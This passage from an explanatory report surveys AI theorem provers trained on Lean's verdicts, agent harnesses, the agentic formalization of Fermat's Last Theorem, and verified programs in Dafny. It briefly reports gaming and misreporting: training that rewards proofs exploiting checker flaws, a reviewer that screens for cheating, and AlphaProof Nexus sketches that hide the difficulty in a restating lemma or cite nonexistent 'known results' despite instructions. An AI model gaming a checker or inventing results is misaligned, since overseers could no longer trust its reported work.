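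This rule favours splits into parts of similar difficulty. Two branches of four tactics score −4, which is better than −6, although both proofs contain eight tactics after the split. The search also works first on the unproved part that looks hardest, by replacing Q with 1 − Q in the formula. If that part turns out to be impossible, AlphaProof has spent little effort on the easy ones.

### Learning from Lean's verdicts

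Training has three stages. The network first learns to predict text using about 300 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematics and code, excluding all Lean code. It then learns to imitate the 300,000 human proof steps from Mathlib. In the main stage, reinforcement learning, AlphaProof repeatedly attempts the 80 million statements and a few thousand that people translated.

A program called the matchmaker chooses which statements AlphaProof attempts. It favours new statements and those that AlphaProof solves only sometimes. Statements that AlphaProof has failed to solve in many attempts get a tenth of the weight, and those it has proved 12 times in a row get a thousandth. Once AlphaProof has disproved a statement, the matchmaker drops it. A first attempt gets 250 rounds of search, and each recent failure raises that number by 17%, up to 16,000.

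Only successful attempts change the network, and failed ones affect only the matchmaker's choices. From each proof or disproof, the policy learns to predict the tactics that worked, and the value function learns to predict how many steps remained. Before a proof counts as a final result, the standard Lean program checks the complete file, and another check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is needed because the search uses private placeholder axioms to handle unfinished goals.

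The main stage used about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's AI chips for 20 days. Translating the problems took another 100,000 TPU-days. Training also made the search more efficient. The final network solved about 30% of past olympiad problems with 300 rounds of search, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more search.

### Training on a single hard problem

When a long search fails, AlphaProof can train on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of the statement, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and a program adds more by systematically changing the assumptions or the goal. The most promising variants are used to generate new ones for up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of the network then trains on the variants and the original problem, using the same reinforcement learning, and stops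 once it has proved the original.

Variants serve the same purpose as the graded inequalities of 2022. The prover has no successful attempts at an unsolved problem to learn from, but it can solve some of the problem's variants, and the steps that solve them may also work on the original.

### The 2024 olympiad

Google DeepMind froze AlphaProof before the 2024 IMO problems came out. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. The judges had said they were mainly interested in whether the system could solve the formal problems, not whether it could translate them. In a side experiment, the automatic translator also produced correct versions of Problems 1, 2 and 6. Problem 5 was so hard to formalize that the experts' first attempts, on the first day, failed.

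Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof, for instance "find all functions such that…". Gemini generated 500 candidate answers to each, always including the right one. AlphaProof spent up to 10 minutes trying to disprove each candidate. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

| Problem | Subject | Result |
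|---|---|---|
| 1 | algebra | solved by AlphaProof |
| 2 | number theory | solved by AlphaProof |
| 3 | combinatorics | unsolved |
| 4 | geometry | solved by AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | combinatorics | unsolved |
| 6 | algebra | solved by AlphaProof |

Two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points out of 42. This was the first time an AI system had reached medal level at the olympiad. The score was the highest in the silver range, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won. Only five contestants solved Problem 6. However, AlphaProof needed two to three days of problem-specific training for each of its three problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours.

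### AlphaProof's scores and limits

Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on the test half of miniF2F, after correcting faulty statements, and on 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry. They also used 189 problems from the Putnam, a contest for undergraduates in the United States and Canada. The table shows the share that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing per problem.

| Method and computing per problem | miniF2F | Past olympiads | Putnam |
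|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Problem-specific training, 50 TPU-days | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Problem-specific training, 500 TPU-days | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Increasing the compute per problem 1,000-fold, from 12 TPU-hours to 500 TPU-days, raised the success rate on the olympiad problems by about 15 percentage points. At an average of 500 TPU-days each, the 258 problems used about 129,000 TPU-days, more than the main training stage. With this largest budget, AlphaProof solved 76% of the number theory problems and 73% of the algebra problems, but only 20% of the combinatorics problems.

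Hubert and colleagues write that most academic groups probably couldn't afford this kind of training, and that more efficient methods are needed because a single problem can take days of computing. They also point out that contest problems use a fixed set of concepts, whereas research mathematics keeps adding new ones.

### The provers that followed

Other groups soon trained provers using Lean's proof checks as feedback. Most had a language model reason at length in ordinary language and then write a whole proof, instead of searching step by step as AlphaProof did.

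Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, used a large general-purpose model to break a theorem into intermediate claims. The model wrote each claim in Lean, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of its proof. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter prover then tried to fill the gaps. When it filled all of them, the researchers combined the complete proof with the large model's reasoning to make a training example. They collected hundreds of these examples and then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if Lean accepted a proof and 0 otherwise. Early in training, they also penalised proofs that left out the planned intermediate claims, which improved accuracy on complex theorems. The final model has 671 billion parameters, and anyone can download it.

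Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, beat that model with an open one of 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of the size. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 88.1% of the miniF2F test problems, compared with 82.4% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. Three methods contributed:

- The model revises failed proofs after reading Lean's error messages. With two rounds of revision, the score rose to 90.4%. When the team withheld the error messages in a separate test, performance fell significantly.
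- The team made new problems from failed attempts. Lean can extract an unsolved goal from a broken proof as a statement of its own. As the goal may be false, they also added its negation.
- They averaged the trained model's parameters with those of the model it started from. Late in training, the model succeeded more often on a single attempt but less often over 32, because its attempts had become too similar. Averaging restored some of the variety.

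ByteDance did not release Seed-Prover for others to run. According to *Seed-Prover* (2025), the system writes and proves separate lemmas, or intermediate results, before the main theorem, so that it can keep them and combine them across attempts. For the hardest problems, it first proposes about 5,000 conjectures and tries to prove or disprove each one. After some days it has several thousand proved facts, and it uses the best few hundred to attempt the main theorem. At the 2025 olympiad, after humans translated the problems, ByteDance's systems solved four of the six by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. A separate geometry program solved one of the five.

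Seed-Prover's successor, Seed-Prover 1.5, can call Lean, Python and a search tool for Mathlib while it works on a proof, and it keeps each lemma that Lean accepts. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, the share of training problems the system solved rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10.

| System | Date | miniF2F test problems | PutnamBench |
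|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | April 2025 | 88.9% | 49 of 658 |
| Seed-Prover | July 2025 | 99.6% | 331 of 657 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | August 2025 | 92.6% | 86 of 644 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | December 2025 | not reported | 580 of 660 |

PutnamBench is a collection of Putnam problems in Lean that has grown over time. The scores are each system's best, and the computing budgets differ widely. Lin and colleagues credit DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with 47 Putnam problems rather than 49. *Seed-Prover 1.5* lists AlphaProof at 56.1% alongside scores on the full benchmark, but that figure is for AlphaProof's own 189-problem selection.

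### Where the benchmarks stand

These contest benchmarks are now of little use for comparing the strongest systems. Seed-Prover had solved all but one of the miniF2F test problems by July 2025. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11 of the 12 problems from the December 2025 Putnam contest within nine hours. By April 2026, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent had each solved all 12, according to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026).

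When a system solves nearly every problem in a benchmark, a remaining problem may be unsolved because its statement is wrong. Hubert and colleagues found statements in the original miniF2F that were false as written, and *Seed-Prover 1.5* reports significant errors in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems.

At the end of 2025, provers still differed in how well they handled more advanced mathematics. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 80 of 100 problems at the level of honours or graduate courses, but only 33 of 100 at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams. Its developers wrote that their systems were still some distance from helping with open research problems. By April 2026, AxiomProver and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, had each produced Lean proofs that settled open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

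### Why a checker gives a cleaner reward than people do

Developers often train chatbots on human ratings. People compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to score well with that network. This works poorly for long proofs. *Seed-Prover* points out that every step of a proof in ordinary language needs careful checking, which is extremely difficult to automate and hard even for people.

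A judge's small errors do the most damage on hard problems, where valid proofs are rare. Suppose 1% of a network's attempts are valid, and a judge accepts all of those but also 1% of the invalid ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 valid proofs and 99 invalid ones, so about half of the new training data is invalid. Training on this data makes the network repeat those mistakes more often, and the next round of data may be worse. A sound checker accepts only the 100 valid proofs. It also gives the same verdict every time and needs no human attention, so AlphaProof could work through 80 million statements, far more than people could have graded.

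If the checker has a flaw, however, training rewards any proof that exploits it. Unlike a human grader, the checker also gives no partial credit, so a proof with one small gap gets the same reward as nonsense. Ren and colleagues note that most attempts on hard problems fail and so provide no positive signal. Intermediate claims, problem variants and goals from failed proofs all help by giving the network smaller tasks that it can complete.

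Training can also work with a less reliable reward than a formal checker's. DeepSeek-Math-V2, a model that writes proofs in ordinary language, had a near-perfect score on the 2024 Putnam contest. Given this success, *Seed-Prover 1.5* asks whether formal proving is still worth the extra effort. It argues that it is, because Lean's verdicts are trustworthy and a model can train on them without limit. Its results suggest that training on Lean's verdicts works, but they don't show that training on ordinary-language proofs would have done worse.

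### What the verdict does not reward

Training a network only on Lean's verdicts doesn't reward it for writing clearly. The AlphaProof proofs printed in the paper's supplement are very hard to read. One of them, for a Putnam problem about an integral, uses a single word to handle the impossible case in which there are no real numbers. The proofs also use `and` as the name of a variable. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours proofs with few tactics, but a single tactic can be long and cryptic. Mathematicians often read a proof to learn why a theorem is true, and these proofs are little help with that.

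Lean's check also doesn't show whether a result is relevant. Seed-Prover uses a language model to judge which of its thousands of proved facts bear on the main theorem. Seed-Prover 1.5 has a similar problem with its proof outlines, in which `sorry` stands in for the proof of each lemma. Lean accepts an outline whose only lemma restates the theorem, though this makes no progress, and it accepts one that relies on a false lemma. During training, the developers therefore reward an outline only if it passes Lean's check, it has at least three lemmas, and a language model rates it highly. A bad outline only wastes computing time, because Lean still checks the finished proof.

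The checker's verdict also does not depend on whether the formal statement matches the original problem. Lin and colleagues report that when people examined a sample of the unsolved problems in an existing training set, over 80% were wrong translations. Wrong translations in training mostly waste computing time, and AlphaProof could even learn from them, but one in a claimed result is a serious error. When ByteDance ran Seed-Prover 1.5 on Lean versions of Erdős's problems, the system sometimes proved a trivial or simplified version because the translation was faulty. Lean accepted those proofs, so the developers had to identify them and leave them off the list of solved problems.

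## General-purpose models working with a proof assistant

AlphaProof and Seed-Prover learned to write Lean proofs by training on whether Lean accepted their attempts. By the autumn of 2026 they had fallen behind general-purpose language models, the kind that companies sell for conversation and programming. These models write part of a proof, read Lean's error messages, correct it and continue. Companies disclose little about their training data, but it probably includes some Lean code, since much of it is public. Still, the developers did not build these models as provers, and users can switch to a newer model without training anything.

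### Why a single attempt rarely works

In 2025 general-purpose models were poor at Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) report in *APOLLO* that OpenAI's o3-mini proved 3.3% of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each. Kimina-Prover, a specialised model with only 7 billion parameters, proved 52.5%. Many of the general-purpose models' failures came from trivial errors, such as using the syntax of Lean 3, the previous version of the language.

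Later models know the syntax better but still struggle to write a long proof without a mistake. Kung, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEAP* on 60 olympiad-style problems with Lean statements, 30 basic and 30 advanced. Given 128 attempts at each basic problem, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found valid Lean proofs for six of them, and it still solved only six when the team gave it a correct proof in ordinary language. Human graders had given the older Gemini 2.5 Pro 55.2% for its ordinary-language proofs of the basic problems, so the main difficulty was writing correct Lean rather than finding the mathematical idea.

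A model is more likely to make a mistake in a longer proof. If it has an independent 98% chance of getting each line right, it gets a 10-line proof right 82% of the time but a 200-line proof less than 2% of the time. If Lean flags each wrong line and the model can correct it, one mistake no longer ruins the whole attempt.

### The loop step by step

Take the theorem that for every whole number n there is a prime at least as large as n. A model might plan to use the smallest factor of n! + 1, as AlphaProof did, and write the plan as a Lean file with gaps:

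```lean
theorem big_prime (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, n ≤ p ∧ p.Prime := by
  have h1 : (Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1)).Prime := by sorry
  have h2 : n ≤ Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1) := by sorry
  exact ⟨Nat.minFac (n.factorial + 1), h2, h1⟩
```

Each `have` introduces an intermediate claim. Lean warns about the placeholders but accepts the file, which confirms that the theorem follows from `h1` and `h2`. The model can now work on the two claims separately.

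For h1, a search of Mathlib finds `Nat.minFac_prime`, which states that the smallest factor of a number is prime if the number isn't 1. If the model omits this condition, Lean reports a mismatch and displays the claim it expected and the one it received. The model then adds a short proof that n! + 1 is not 1, and Lean accepts h1, which stays proved while the model works on h2. A better search would have finished the task immediately, because Mathlib already contains the whole theorem as `Nat.exists_infinite_primes`.

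A harness is the software around the model that runs Lean and the search tools, passes their output to the model, and decides when to stop. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple harness developed at Meta. The model edits a single file, and Lean compiles it after every edit. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks it against the original statement and rejects placeholders and new axioms. After a rejection, a language model summarizes what the transcript shows was proved and what failed, and the prover continues from the same file with that summary. The loop ends when a proof passes or the budget runs out. Some successful runs included more than 1,000 summaries or lasted up to 95 hours.

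### Repairing a failed proof

Before APOLLO, most provers threw away a failed proof and generated a new one. APOLLO tries to save the correct parts. It takes a complete proof from a model and processes it in stages:

1. It corrects common syntax errors.
2. It finds the lines that don't compile, and removes them or replaces them with `sorry`, until the file compiles.
3. It tries Lean's automatic tactics on each `sorry`.
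4. It turns each remaining `sorry` into a separate lemma, asks the model to prove it, and puts the result through the same stages.
5. It reassembles the proof and compiles it again.

Ospanov and colleagues tested APOLLO on miniF2F with general-purpose and specialised models. The table gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the number of attempts per problem. With APOLLO, the number of attempts is an average and includes attempts at lemmas.

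| Model | Type | Without APOLLO | With APOLLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | general | 24.6% (32) | 40.2% (8) |
| o4-mini | general | 7.0% (1) | 46.7% (15) |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | specialised | 64.7% (25,600) | 65.6% (362) |
| Kimina-Prover, 7B | specialised | 70.8% (1,024) | 75.0% (307) |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 8B | specialised | 84.9% (128) | 84.9% (63) |

Repair helped the general models most, since many of their proofs had a sound structure and failed on details. For the specialised models, it mainly reduced the number of attempts needed. The figures without APOLLO come from other papers, so the conditions were not identical.

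### Which parts of the loop matter most

APOLLO prescribes every repair step. Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, removed most of that structure to measure what each part contributes. Their agent, AxProverBase, has a language model that proposes a proof, a reviewer that compiles it and looks for cheating, and a memory that carries information to the next attempt. They ran it on 100 random problems from PutnamBench, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and added one part at a time:

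- Independent attempts without feedback solved few problems, and more attempts hardly helped.
- Feeding back the last failed attempt and its errors gave the largest improvement. The model still tended to repeat older mistakes.
- Memory gave the second-largest improvement. Short notes that the model kept for itself worked better than a record of its last five attempts: it proved 7% more theorems at 20% lower cost.
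- Tools for searching Mathlib and the web helped least.

With 20 independent attempts, every model the team tried solved only about 5% of the problems. Inside the loop, the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Requena and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from the loop, which amplifies the differences between models.

Much of that gap came from the interface, however. Mistakes in the import lines that load parts of Mathlib caused 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, but about 1% or less of the Claude models' errors. This error can't occur in h1, because the file already imports all of Mathlib. When Moalla and colleagues ran Gemini 3 Flash on the same 100 problems with a budget of $20 each, it solved 18 in AxProverBase and 69 in h1. In h1 it also outperformed Opus 4.5 running in AxProverBase on the same budget.

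Search also mattered more in h1, where the model can look something up, try it and look again. Without its search and inspection tools, Gemini 3 Flash solved 49 of the 100 problems instead of 69. Having any one of the tools recovered most of the loss, so the model needs some way to look things up, but it doesn't need a particular tool.

The amount of text a model keeps in view also affects how many problems it solves. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 problems when h1 summarised the transcript after every turn, 72 with ten turns between summaries, and 60 with 200 turns. Frequent summaries discard useful detail and waste money, since rereading stored text typically costs a tenth as much as reading new text. Very long transcripts seem to make the model's work worse.

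The harness also has to keep the model from stopping too early. Claude Code, Anthropic's general programming agent, solved 63 of 100 hard algebra problems with Claude Opus 4.8. It solved 73 when given h1's instructions and Lean tools, and h1 itself solved 83. Claude Code can stop without submitting a proof or after one is rejected, whereas h1 starts another round.

### Planning and shared lemmas

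LEAP imposes more structure than h1. For each goal, it first has the model write a proof in ordinary language, translate it into Lean and revise it using Lean's error messages. If that fails, the model plans a set of lemmas and writes a Lean sketch that proves the goal from them. Lean checks the sketch, and a language model judges whether the lemmas are relevant and easier than the goal. LEAP then works on each lemma in the same way and backtracks if a plan fails.

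LEAP stores its goals, plans and lemmas in a graph. A goal may have several plans, and proving all the lemmas in any one of them proves the goal. Plans that need the same lemma share one entry for it, so LEAP proves it only once. The model can also propose lemmas that aren't needed yet but may be needed later.

Kung and colleagues tested the parts separately, all with Gemini 3.1 Pro. One attempt with up to 20 revisions solved 11 of the 30 basic problems, while 128 independent attempts solved six. Revisions did not help the specialised Goedel-Prover-V2, which solved three problems with 128 attempts and two with revisions. It had learned to write Lean proofs, but revising a hard proof takes skill at interpreting errors and keeping track of earlier changes.

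The shared graph also helped. A version of LEAP that could not share lemmas between branches solved 22 basic and 12 advanced problems, while the full system solved 25 and 17. These differences are small, and four of the five additional advanced problems came from algebra and number theory. The evidence for the planning review comes from a single problem, A5 of the 2025 Putnam contest, which LEAP solved in two runs with the reviewer and failed to solve in eight without it. In one failure, the model unfolded some definitions and folded them up again, ending with a lemma identical to a goal it already had. Lean accepted this step because it was valid, and the system kept repeating it.

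LEAP solved 42 of the 60 problems. Numina-Lean-Agent, which gives a coding agent optional tools, solved 20 with the same Gemini model and 36 with Opus 4.5. Aristotle, which has specialised proving components, solved 29. LEAP solved only two of the 14 geometry problems.

These results don't settle whether the harness has to impose a plan. Moalla and colleagues compared h1, which leaves planning to the model, with Goedel-Architect, which plans a graph of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open model. On PutnamBench's 672 problems, h1 solved 598 in one run at about $1.08 per problem, and Goedel-Architect solved 597 in the best of four runs at about $1.47. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 also solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam contest, as LEAP had. Nobody has compared the two systems on LEAP's harder olympiad problems, where the shared graph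 made the most difference.

### Overtaking the specialised provers

AxProverBase beat the open specialised provers by a wide margin, at an average cost of $12.60 per problem, but scored below Seed-Prover 1.5, the strongest specialised prover with published scores on both benchmarks. By October 2026, newer models in a better harness had passed Seed-Prover 1.5. FATE-X, in the table, is a set of 100 algebra problems at or beyond the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

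| System | Specially trained prover? | PutnamBench | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | yes | 7.1% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | yes | 13.0% | 0% |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | yes | 87.9% | 33% |
| AxProverBase with Claude Opus 4.5 | no | 54.7% | 24% |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | no | 89.0% | 43% |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 (PutnamBench) or GPT-5.6 Sol (FATE-X) | no | 99.7% | 90% |

The computing budgets and the versions of PutnamBench differ. Moalla and colleagues also compared h1 with AlphaProof on 100 formal statements of research conjectures that mathematicians have since settled. AlphaProof had solved 50. DeepSeek V4 Flash in h1 also solved 50, with an estimated budget of less than $0.30 per problem, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 78.

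### Open problems: AlphaProof Nexus

All these benchmarks have known answers. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system built on Gemini 3.1 Pro, on open problems. Their main source was a collection of Lean statements of problems by Paul Erdős. Nexus attempted all 353 open problems available there at the time and solved nine, about 2.5%. After each success, experts checked that the Lean statement matched the original conjecture.

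Problem 125, open since 1996, concerns the sums formed by adding a number that uses only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) to a number that uses only 0 and 1 in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question was whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N for every large enough N, and Nexus proved that they don't.

In one run, Gemini wrote a sketch and passed its gaps to AlphaProof, which filled the easier ones but not the central claim. Gemini split that claim into smaller lemmas, including one that some power of 3 comes close to some power of 4 and another that the sums leave large gaps near such powers. AlphaProof then proved all the remaining goals.

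The full system adds two features to a basic loop between Gemini and Lean. It can call AlphaProof, and its agents share a pool of sketches that a cheaper model ranks by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The team later tested simpler versions on the nine solved problems. The basic loop also solved all nine and was cheaper on most of them, but on problems 125 and 138 the full system cost between a fifth and a half as much. AlphaProof alone and the basic loop with smaller Gemini models both solved none.

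The comparison is biased because the team chose the nine problems that the full system had solved. It shows that the basic agent could have found those proofs, but not how many of the other 344 problems it might have solved. Kung and colleagues report that LEAP also solved all nine.

Tsoukalas and colleagues put the cost at a few hundred dollars per solved problem, excluding failed searches. If a failed search cost as much as a successful one, say $300, the 353 searches would have cost about $106,000 in total, or nearly $12,000 per solution. Failed searches may well cost more, since they can run for up to 3,000 rounds.

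The team also had Gemini translate 492 open conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences into Lean. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove that the formal definition gave the sequence's first few terms. It proved 44 conjectures (about 9%) that a manual review judged correctly stated and previously unproved.

When Nexus failed, its best sketches often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. Nexus did this even when instructed not to. Other sketches relied on "known results" that turned out not to exist. A reader might have accepted such a sketch if it were written in ordinary language, but in Lean the missing part remains visible as a `sorry`.

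Later runs suggest that simpler systems are catching up. Moalla and colleagues compared h1 with the full Nexus system on five of the Erdős problems, with the same Gemini model. One long h1 run succeeded 82.5% of the time, and a successful search cost $121 on average. Nexus succeeded 76% of the time, at an average of $317. On problem 125, though, all 16 h1 runs failed when Lean timed out. With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 then settled eight of 236 other targets listed as open.

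### How agents formalized Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. AI work on the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 produced new mathematics, whereas Anthropic's formal version of Fermat's theorem contributed verification. It translated the known argument, and much of the theory behind it, into Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London leads a project with the same goal, funded from 2024 to 2029.

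Anthropic used an internal general-purpose model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Working in a single file, as in h1, doesn't scale to a project of this size. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why having many agents fill gaps in a shared set of files also fails. Changing one lemma forces Lean to recompile every file that depends on it, and agents editing the same files interfere with each other.

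Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab, stores every statement separately from its proof. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's main idea as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent can prove a theorem by importing other statements from the platform, including unproved ones, which become tasks for other agents. The platform treats a statement as proved once it has a proof and everything it depends on is proved too. Each statement also has an ordinary-language description, so agents can search for results to reuse.

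Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a day-by-day account of dozens of agents that started on August 7, 2026, and worked in parallel. Other agents checked most statements before anyone tried to prove them, and caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a lemma by a general argument, but another worked out a specific case and found a counterexample before anyone had tried to prove the lemma.

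The agents' time estimates were often far too long. One agent estimated that a step would take weeks, but another finished it in 2 hours and 16 minutes, partly because it had already proved the hard part in another form. On the evening of August 17, an agent proved the last open statement, and within a minute the platform marked the whole theorem as proved.

The agents proved about 30,300 theorems, and the final proof uses 29,511 of them. During the run, people wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally set priorities, such as asking for Mazur's theorem, a major step, to be finished soon. The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor's published exposition of Wiles's proof, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files from the Imperial project and an earlier formalization of a special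 case. Because Prove2Me checks each proof separately, the team then recompiled everything as a single project and ran independent checking programs on it.

The run used about six billion output tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem in the final proof. At $25 per million, for example, the output would cost about $150,000, not counting the text that the agents read. In a smaller Anthropic project, agents using three personal Claude subscriptions took three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

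The result is hard to maintain. According to an assessment that Claude wrote and Anthropic published, roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word. Compiling the project takes almost six hours on a 96-core machine. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean, 26% of the proof files had to change, and 19% needed individual repair. The assessment concludes that the code is far from meeting Mathlib's standards, although people could use parts of it as a guide for library code.

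### What a newer model adds

Developers can improve a system that runs a general-purpose model in a loop with a proof assistant by switching to a better model, but they have to retrain a specialised prover for it to benefit from progress elsewhere. Requena and colleagues add that specialised models can become outdated quickly because new versions of Lean and Mathlib appear often.

Moalla and colleagues measured the model's effect by changing it while keeping h1 the same. On FormalQualBench, a set of 23 theorems at the level of doctoral qualifying exams, Claude Opus 4.7 solved nine and its successor, Opus 4.8, 13. On the 2025 Putnam contest, the same change raised the score from 11 problems to all 12 and cut the average cost from $25.97 to $7.87 per problem. On the research conjectures with known answers, GPT-5.6 Sol matched Gemini 3.1 Pro's results with a budget of less than $9 per problem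 instead of $25.

They relate this to the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods using more computation eventually tend to beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Elaborate workflows helped with some models, but the advantage often disappeared with the next model. MerLean, which prescribes a workflow, solved ten FormalQualBench theorems with Opus 4.7, one more than h1. With Opus 4.8, h1 overtook MerLean. Some human design still helps, as shown by the difference between AxProverBase and h1 and by Prove2Me's role in the Fermat project.

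Using general-purpose models makes it more likely that networks will find certificates often enough and without too much computation, because companies improve these models for reasons that have little to do with proofs. The guarantee is no weaker, since Lean checks every proof the same way, whichever model wrote it.

Newer models may also score better because they saw a benchmark's solutions during training, and outsiders can't measure how much this helped. The 2026 olympiad is a cleaner test because GPT-5.6 Sol came out before the olympiad problems. Given formal statements, the model solved all six problems in h1, at about $8 each. Two years earlier, AlphaProof had needed days of extra training for each problem it solved.

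## Programs that come with proofs

The theorems so far have been about numbers, shapes and functions, but a theorem can also be about a program. It can state, for example, that a sorting program puts every possible list in order.

### What it means to prove a program correct

A program's specification usually has a precondition, which describes the inputs the program must handle, and a postcondition, which describes what must be true when it finishes. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, lets programmers write both next to the code. This Dafny method finds the largest number in a list:

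```dafny
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
  ensures m in a
{
  m := a[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |a|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |a|
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> a[i] <= m
    invariant m in a
  {
    if a[k] > m { m := a[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `|a|` is the length of the list and `a[0]` is its first element. The `requires` line is the precondition that the list isn't empty, since an empty list has no largest element. The two `ensures` lines are the postcondition that no element is greater than `m` and that `m` is in the list. Without the second line, a method that returned the largest element plus one would also meet the specification.

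The method goes through the list and keeps the largest number so far in m. For the list 3, 7, 5, m starts at 3, becomes 7 and stays at 7. To cover lists of every length, the proof uses loop invariants, which are statements that hold every time the program reaches the top of the loop. The main invariant here is that none of the first k elements is greater than m. The verifier checks it as follows:

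1. It holds at the start, when k is 1 and m is `a[0]`.
2. If it holds before a pass through the loop, it holds afterwards. Either `a[k]` is greater than m, in which case m takes its value and is still at least as large as the earlier elements, or `a[k]` isn't greater and m can stay as it is.
3. When the loop ends, k equals the length of the list, so no element of the whole list is greater than m. This is the first `ensures` line.

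Dafny also checks that the loop ends and that the program never reads past the end of the list. It infers a loop's effect only from its invariants, so if the programmer deletes the main invariant, the method still works, but Dafny can no longer prove the postcondition. Much of the work in verifying a program, for both people and models, is finding invariants that are strong enough to imply the result and that every pass through the loop preserves.

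### Solvers and proof assistants

The programmer writes no proof for this method. Dafny turns each check into a logical formula and passes it to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which looks for values that would make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If the solver establishes that there are none, the check holds for every list. Verus does the same for programs in Rust, a popular language for systems software. Both normally use the solver Z3. For harder programs, people have to help the solver by stating intermediate lemmas.

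The other route is a full proof in a proof assistant such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle. One can write the program in Lean itself, where the natural definition of the largest element is recursive: for a list that starts with x, it is the larger of x and the largest element of the rest. The proof then goes by induction on the length of the list. Gopinathan, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, discusses a larger example, a Lean implementation of the zlib compression format. Its theorem is that decompressing compressed data gives back the original, for inputs under 1 GB. (The bug was in the software that runs Lean programs, which the theorem takes for granted.)

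A user can also define in Lean or Rocq what each instruction of a processor or another programming language does, and then prove theorems about programs written for it. This takes more preparation, but it works for existing software.

Solvers save a great deal of routine work, but they can fail to prove a true formula, and small changes can make a working proof fail. Slides published in June by the Lean project (Lean, 2026) describe this problem in Z3, a solver that Leonardo de Moura created before he founded Lean. Microsoft used Z3 to catch thousands of defects, but when people tried to verify whole programs with it, minor edits to the code broke the proofs. In a proof assistant, the author has to supply more of the argument, but a small kernel checks the result. Users of Dafny and Verus have to trust the solver, a much larger program.

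### What verification used to cost

The usual benchmark for verification effort is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that people verified in Isabelle. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the verification took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. That is about two lines of verified C per person per working day. Few companies would pay for that much work on ordinary software.

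Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change the economics of proving programs correct, because models can write the proofs and the checker rejects invalid ones. Kleppmann would then prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handcrafted code without one. An engineer at Galois reported in *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone but still needed a person as its "project manager".

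### Benchmarks of verified code generation

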